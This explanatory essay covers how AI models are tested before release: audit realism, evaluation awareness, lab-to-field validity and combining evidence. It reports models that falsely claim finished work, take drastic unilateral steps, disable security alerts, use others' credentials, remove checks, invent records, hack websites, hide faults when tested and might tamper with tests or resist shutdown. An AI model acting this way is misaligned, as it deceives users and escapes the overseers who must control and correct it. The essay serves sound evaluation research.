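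A common failure can also go undetected if the grader misses it. The comparison after release uses the same grader as the forecast. If that grader catches only half of a model's lies, both figures will be half the true rate, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Evaluators therefore still need invented scenarios for dangers that are rare or new. In a Petri audit, one AI model, the auditor, gets a short instruction about what to test. It then plays the user and simulates the tools over many turns while the model under test responds. But these audits look artificial. Earlier work measured this with the realism win rate, which is how often an audit transcript is judged more realistic than the real transcript it is paired with.

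*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a tool made the first message more convincing but did not improve audits as a whole. Real materials helped much more in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, where Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from actual use. The average win rate in audits for cheating on coding tasks rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models cheated about as often as before. Perhaps the artificial look had not affected their behaviour, or perhaps they could still recognise the improved audits as tests, since the win rate remained well short of 50%.

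Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make every step of an audit more realistic. Before each of its turns, the auditor drafts a message or tool result. A separate copy of the model under test reads the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy compares the two versions and keeps the one that seems more real. In the main version, the auditor starts with four drafts and puts each through two rounds of this process. The four resulting drafts then go through a knockout tournament, and the audit continues with the winner. The model under test never sees the discarded drafts.

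Their second technique is for coding. An agent such as Claude Code consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The researchers ran the model inside the real harness and intercepted the traffic between the two so the auditor could control what the model saw. The table gives the realism win rates for each technique. The coding column comes from a separate set of 24 scenarios, half of which are rewordings of the other half.

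| Model under test | Standard audit | With refined drafts | Standard coding audit | With real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

These gains are modest. Opus 4.8 still picked the real transcript 93% of the time after the refinement. The researchers tried the real harness on only a few scenarios, and its gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the two techniques helped further in the coding scenarios, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%.

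The models may have recognized the safety tests so easily because the subject matter was suspicious. To check, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with its source session, so that both had the same, usually harmless task. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still had win rates below 20% with both techniques. Much of what gives these audits away must therefore lie in the simulated surroundings.

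### What realism costs

An auditor that makes every step look ordinary tends to drift from what it was supposed to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had AI judges score how closely each audit kept to its instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 but only slightly for the other three models. The cause was GPT-5.5's advice as a critic. About 9% of its critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, and using Opus 4.8 as the critic restored the score. Realism also improved in audits that stayed on subject, so drift does not explain the whole gain in realism.

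More realistic audits, which were longer, less blatant and more gradual, also brought out different misbehaviour. In the standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's bad score came from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator on its own initiative. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to ignore it and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5's misbehaviour score fell. Sonnet 4.6 got worse. It had refused when the harm was stated openly, but went along with harm that came up in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't.

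A fall in misbehaviour is hard to interpret. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges reduced sabotage almost to nothing. The artificial set-up may have caused the earlier sabotage. But a test that seldom gives a model a reason to misbehave will also show little misbehaviour, even if the model would sabotage its users under the right conditions.

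Refinement also takes a lot of computing. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested using a similar amount to give the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, so that it could try many versions of the same scenario. The worst version from each long audit showed more misbehaviour than the refined audits did, but it was less realistic. Even the most realistic versions reached a win rate of only 18% for Sonnet 4.6, against 28% with refinement on the same scenarios. More attempts are therefore more useful for finding as many faults as possible, at least while models rarely behave well just for the test. Realism matters more when someone suspects that a model is doing so.

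Copies of the model under test criticise and choose the material during refinement, so the model could in principle steer the audit towards harmless scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no reasoning about doing this and expect that they could detect it in current models. Copies of the same model also produce the realism win rate, so some of the measured gain may reflect what that particular model rates as realistic.

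Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a compromise that Ivanov and Africa proposed in 2026. The evaluator replays a record of an agent's real work and adds a test prompt at the end. The evaluator can then choose which danger to test, as in an invented scenario, but has to invent only the last step.

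## What a pre-deployment result can support

The best data on how much we can learn from an imperfect test come from psychology and economics, where researchers have often studied the same question in a laboratory and in ordinary life.

### How well laboratory results predict the field

In 1999, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman compared laboratory and field results on 38 topics in psychology. The effect sizes had a correlation of 0.73, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect straight-line match, and they concluded that psychology laboratories were doing quite well. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the analysis with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. He found almost the same overall correlation, but large differences between fields.

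| Field | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that changed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology of work and organisations | 0.89 | 2 of 71 |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 21 of 80 |
| All psychology | 0.71 | 30 of 215 |

Without the studies of work, the overall correlation falls to 0.55. Small effects were the least reliable, changing direction 22.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for large ones.

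Chance could account for some of these reversals. Suppose an effect is the same in both settings but only as large as the standard error of each estimate. Each estimate then has a 16% chance of having the wrong sign, and the two will have opposite signs about 27% of the time.

Laboratory results were much worse at predicting the size of an effect. The average effect was 0.17 in both settings, but the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.18, so the typical error was about as large as the average effect. Mitchell doubts that one figure for all of psychology means much. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, he said that external validity has to be taken "finding by finding, setting by setting".

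Economists have argued about the same question. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) gives five reasons why people may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it. An experimenter is watching them, the choice may have a moral side, the context is different, the stakes are often small, and the participants are volunteers.

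Levitt and List's best example is List's study of sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, paying more got a buyer a better card only if the dealer had a reputation to protect. Levitt and List also describe an experiment on charity by Benz and Meier, in which people who had never given to the charities involved in real life gave away 60% of their money in the laboratory.

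The economist Colin Camerer disagreed with Levitt and List. According to *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015), he thought the five factors mattered less than they claimed, and that experimenters could change most of them to match a particular setting. He saw no evidence that experiments designed to match a setting fail to predict behaviour there. He also argued that many experiments test general principles and don't need to predict behaviour in any particular setting.

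Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, tried to settle the matter with data. They found about 80 relevant papers but only 12 pairs of studies similar enough to compare. Across these pairs, the rank correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73, which supports Camerer's view.

Coppock and Green warn that selective reporting could produce a correlation as high as 0.73. In their hypothetical example, eight pairs of results have a correlation of 0.14, but leaving out two of the pairs that disagree raises it to 0.76. Researchers whose laboratory and field results conflict may well not publish both, so the true correlation could be much lower.

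Kessler and Vesterlund point out that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Levitt and List accept that the direction of a laboratory effect probably holds elsewhere, but they doubt that its size does. Direction also carries over much more easily than size. A change that raises an outcome in the laboratory will also raise it elsewhere unless something in the new setting reverses the effect. The size carries over only if the effect doesn't depend on anything else that differs between the settings and each extra unit of the cause adds the same amount.

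### Direction, ranking and rate

Someone testing an AI model may want to know whether a change made the model better, which of several models is best, or how often a model will fail. A test can give the right answer to the first two questions and still give a very wrong answer to the third. In this invented example, three models take two different tests.

| Model | Failure rate in use | Test A: ten times too hard | Test B: as hard, but model Z recognises it |
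|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3% | 3% | 3% |
| Y | 0.6% | 6% | 6% |
| Z | 1.2% | 12% | 1% |

Test A gets every rate wrong but ranks the models correctly, so a developer who replaced Z with Y would rightly see an improvement. Test B makes the worst model look like the best. A test preserves the ranking if it distorts every model's rate by the same increasing function, even if nobody knows how large the distortion is. To work out the rates in use, testers also need to know its size. OpenAI's test of whether agents respect warnings seems closer to test A, since Hsu and Arnesen found that it put six models in roughly the right order but made them all look worse than they were in use.

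How good the evidence has to be depends on the decision. Mitchell notes that even a weak correlation may be enough for a researcher choosing what to study next, while a strong one may not be enough for a government agency about to fund a programme. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs only a ranking. To decide whether to release the better version, the developer needs at least an upper limit on its failure rate, because it could rank higher and still fail too often.

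### What different AI results show

If a model completes a difficult task in a test, it has the ability, unless it had seen the answer, cheated or got lucky. This is about the firmest conclusion a test can support, and it doesn't require realistic conditions. Even a low success rate can matter. A model with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, which is enough for someone who can check the results and keep trying. How much ordinary users would get out of the ability remains uncertain, as the trials with patients and laboratory novices showed.

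A test in which the model doesn't complete the task is weaker evidence than one in which it does, because the model may have lacked a tool or enough time, or may have underperformed on purpose.

Finding a failure also proves that the model can behave badly in at least one situation. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science blog that how much such a finding should change our view of the risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly come up in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. The failure rate in the audit doesn't settle either question, because an auditor keeps changing the scenario until something goes wrong. Failure rates aren't a fair way to compare models either, since the auditor may have found the most provocative version of a scenario for one model and missed it for another.

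If evaluators know how often the situation comes up in use and how often the model misbehaves in it, they can multiply the two rates to forecast misbehaviour, as with any deliberately hard test.

The hardest result to interpret is a test that finds nothing. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the conditions tested. If the question is whether a model has some dangerous tendency at all, the answer depends on how likely the test was to reveal it, which is called the test's sensitivity. Let *c* be the chance, before the test, that the model has the tendency, and *s* the test's sensitivity. If the test raises no false alarms, the chance after a clean result is

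*c*(1 − *s*) / [*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)]

Suppose *c* is 10%. A clean result lowers it to 1.1% if the test's sensitivity is 90%, to 5.3% if it is 50%, and only to 9.1% if it is 10%. Running the same test again doesn't help if it would miss the tendency for the same reason every time.

A forecast of how often a model will fail in use needs the most support. The test cases have to come from the kind of use the forecast covers, the model has to behave the same way in testing as in use, and the grader has to recognise the failures. Deployment simulation is an attempt to meet all three conditions.

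### Naming the system that was tested

A developer can also test one thing and make a claim about another. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that this happens routinely. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

*M* is the model, and *C* is the context, including the users, the task and whoever supervises the work. *S* is the scaffolding, or everything built around the model, such as its standing instructions, memory, tools and screen design.

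In their example, two hospitals use the same model to advise on drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second system will catch dangers that the first misses, but testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference.

Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want every claim about alignment to match the level its evidence comes from. They distinguish four levels: the model, its single responses, its longer interactions with a user, and the deployed system. A developer who has tested only single responses could say that a model gave false answers to 2% of a set of questions, with certain instructions and no tools. That result wouldn't justify calling a product built on the model honest.

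Two outside coders scored 16 benchmarks on eight features of interaction to see what existing tests cover. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers, for instance by giving sources or saying how sure it is. Only one gave even partial credit for letting users control how the model reaches an answer. Four benchmarks measured interaction in some depth, but each covered different parts of it.

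The audit also shows a limit of building tests from real use. WildBench, one of the 16, comes from more than a million real conversations with chatbots, but it scores only a single reply to each. A test built from real conversations has realistic subject matter, but it may still not measure what happens over a long exchange.

This audit is decent evidence about what well-known benchmarks score, and the coders agreed closely. But Vishwarupe and colleagues chose both the benchmarks and the features, mostly from research on how people use computers. They accept that a list drawn from other safety research would give different results. Companies may also measure some of these things privately.

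Their second study tested whether changing the scaffolding has the same effect on every model. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout with four sets of instructions, ranging from a plain chatbot prompt to one telling the model to help users verify its answers. Coders who didn't know which instructions a model had received scored the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for how well the model supported checking its answers.

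The verification instructions raised Claude's average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 whatever its instructions, and Llama did best as a plain chatbot. So a developer who saw the instructions work well with Claude could not have assumed they would work with another model.

The study used a three-point scale and only about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also an old model. The contrast with Claude is too large to dismiss because of the small sample and coarse scale.

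One objection is that testing every combination of model, instructions and tools is impractical. A company with five models, ten sets of instructions and 20 combinations of tools would have 1,000 systems to test, and results from different companies would be hard to compare. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that researchers compare models within a few standard scaffolds and report which ones they used. That would make results easier to compare, but a customer who builds a different system would still have to test it.

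### How developers combine evidence

No single method covers every kind of claim, so developers use several. In December 2026, OpenAI described three that it uses: running fixed tests for known problems, watching how models behave in training and real work, and having AI agents search for new failures.

The fixed tests cover behaviour such as getting around restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI can compare one model with the next because the tests stay the same, but the tests cover only problems that someone has already thought of.

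Watching models do real work can reveal problems that nobody expected. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors miss some misbehaviour. It also notes that when a safeguard prevents harm by blocking an action, OpenAI can't learn what the model would have done next.

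The auditing agents change a task, watch what the model does and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests that measure how often later models repeat these failures.

Combining three methods helps less if they fail for the same reasons. Ariane 5's backup unit, for example, was useless because it ran the same software as the main unit and failed from the same error. Suppose each method misses 30% of serious problems. If the misses are independent, all three will miss the same problem only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But suppose that in 20% of cases the model detects that it is being checked and hides the problem from all three methods. If each method independently misses an eighth of the remaining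 problems, it still misses 30% overall, but all three miss the same problem about 20% of the time.

Anthropic tries to guard against this by using different kinds of argument. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing subtly misaligned models, before it assesses the model's own behaviour.

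Anthropic published a second report in August. According to Kumari, it says the company will keep making its tests more realistic, but will also maintain arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), goes through the argument in Anthropic's August report. The August report splits the risk from misaligned models into the chance that a problem exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. It supports a low figure for each with several claims, the first of which is that current models are bad at acting covertly, for example at planning something without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Together the claims imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic rates it one step higher, as low, to allow for errors in the argument.

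Anthropic's lines of argument are less independent than they look. It acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if models turned out to be good at acting covertly, and the evidence that they are bad at it comes largely from tests, which a covertly capable model might recognise.

Monitoring can also miss problems. As thezvi points out, models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

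### Can better tests justify a release?

People who have studied these reports disagree about how far the tests can be relied on. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It recommended investigating awareness more deeply, which suggests it thought better testing could reduce the problem.

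METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) went further about a different part of the February report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, but METR did not think the report adequately supported this. That doesn't imply the risk is high, because a model can be safe even if nobody has produced good evidence that it is.

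Anthropic maintains that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi replies that if a model is dangerously misaligned, awareness undermines them much more. In the formula for a clean result, *s* has to be the test's sensitivity to dangerous tendencies. Evaluators can measure how often their tests catch ordinary faults, such as false claims about finished work, but a model has little reason to hide those. It would have more reason to hide a dangerous aim, so the same test could catch 90% of ordinary faults and far fewer of the dangerous ones.

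Better tests can still justify many releases. If a writing assistant fails, the user usually notices and can correct the mistake, and the developer can withdraw the model. For that kind of use, a forecast based on real conversations and a cautious staged release seem good enough. Demanding more would also mean relying on alternatives to testing, which aren't very reliable yet. Attempts to detect test awareness from a model's internal activity have failed even in easy cases, and arguments about training incentives are hard to check.

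That case is much harder to make for a model that controls critical infrastructure. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model that seemed cooperative in testing could collect credentials and resist shutdown once it had broad access to a network. It adds that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software used to evaluate them, so a misaligned model might be able to tamper with its own tests.

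For a single clean result to lower the estimated probability of a dangerous tendency from 10% to one in 10,000, the test would have to detect the tendency in about 99.9% of the models that have it. Nobody can show that a behavioural test is that sensitive when the model is trying to pass it.

For such uses, developers need some evidence that holds even if the model behaves well only when tested. They can get part of it by limiting what the model can do. If a bank's software caps an agent's transfers at $500 a day, the cap applies whether or not the agent believes it is being tested.

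Limits like this also need testing, since models have found ways around restrictions before. But evaluators can tell a model to attack the limit as hard as it can, so it doesn't matter whether the model knows it is in a test. OpenAI already checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain the failures its auditors provoke. A model might still hold back during the attack, so evaluators should also attack the limit themselves and with other models.
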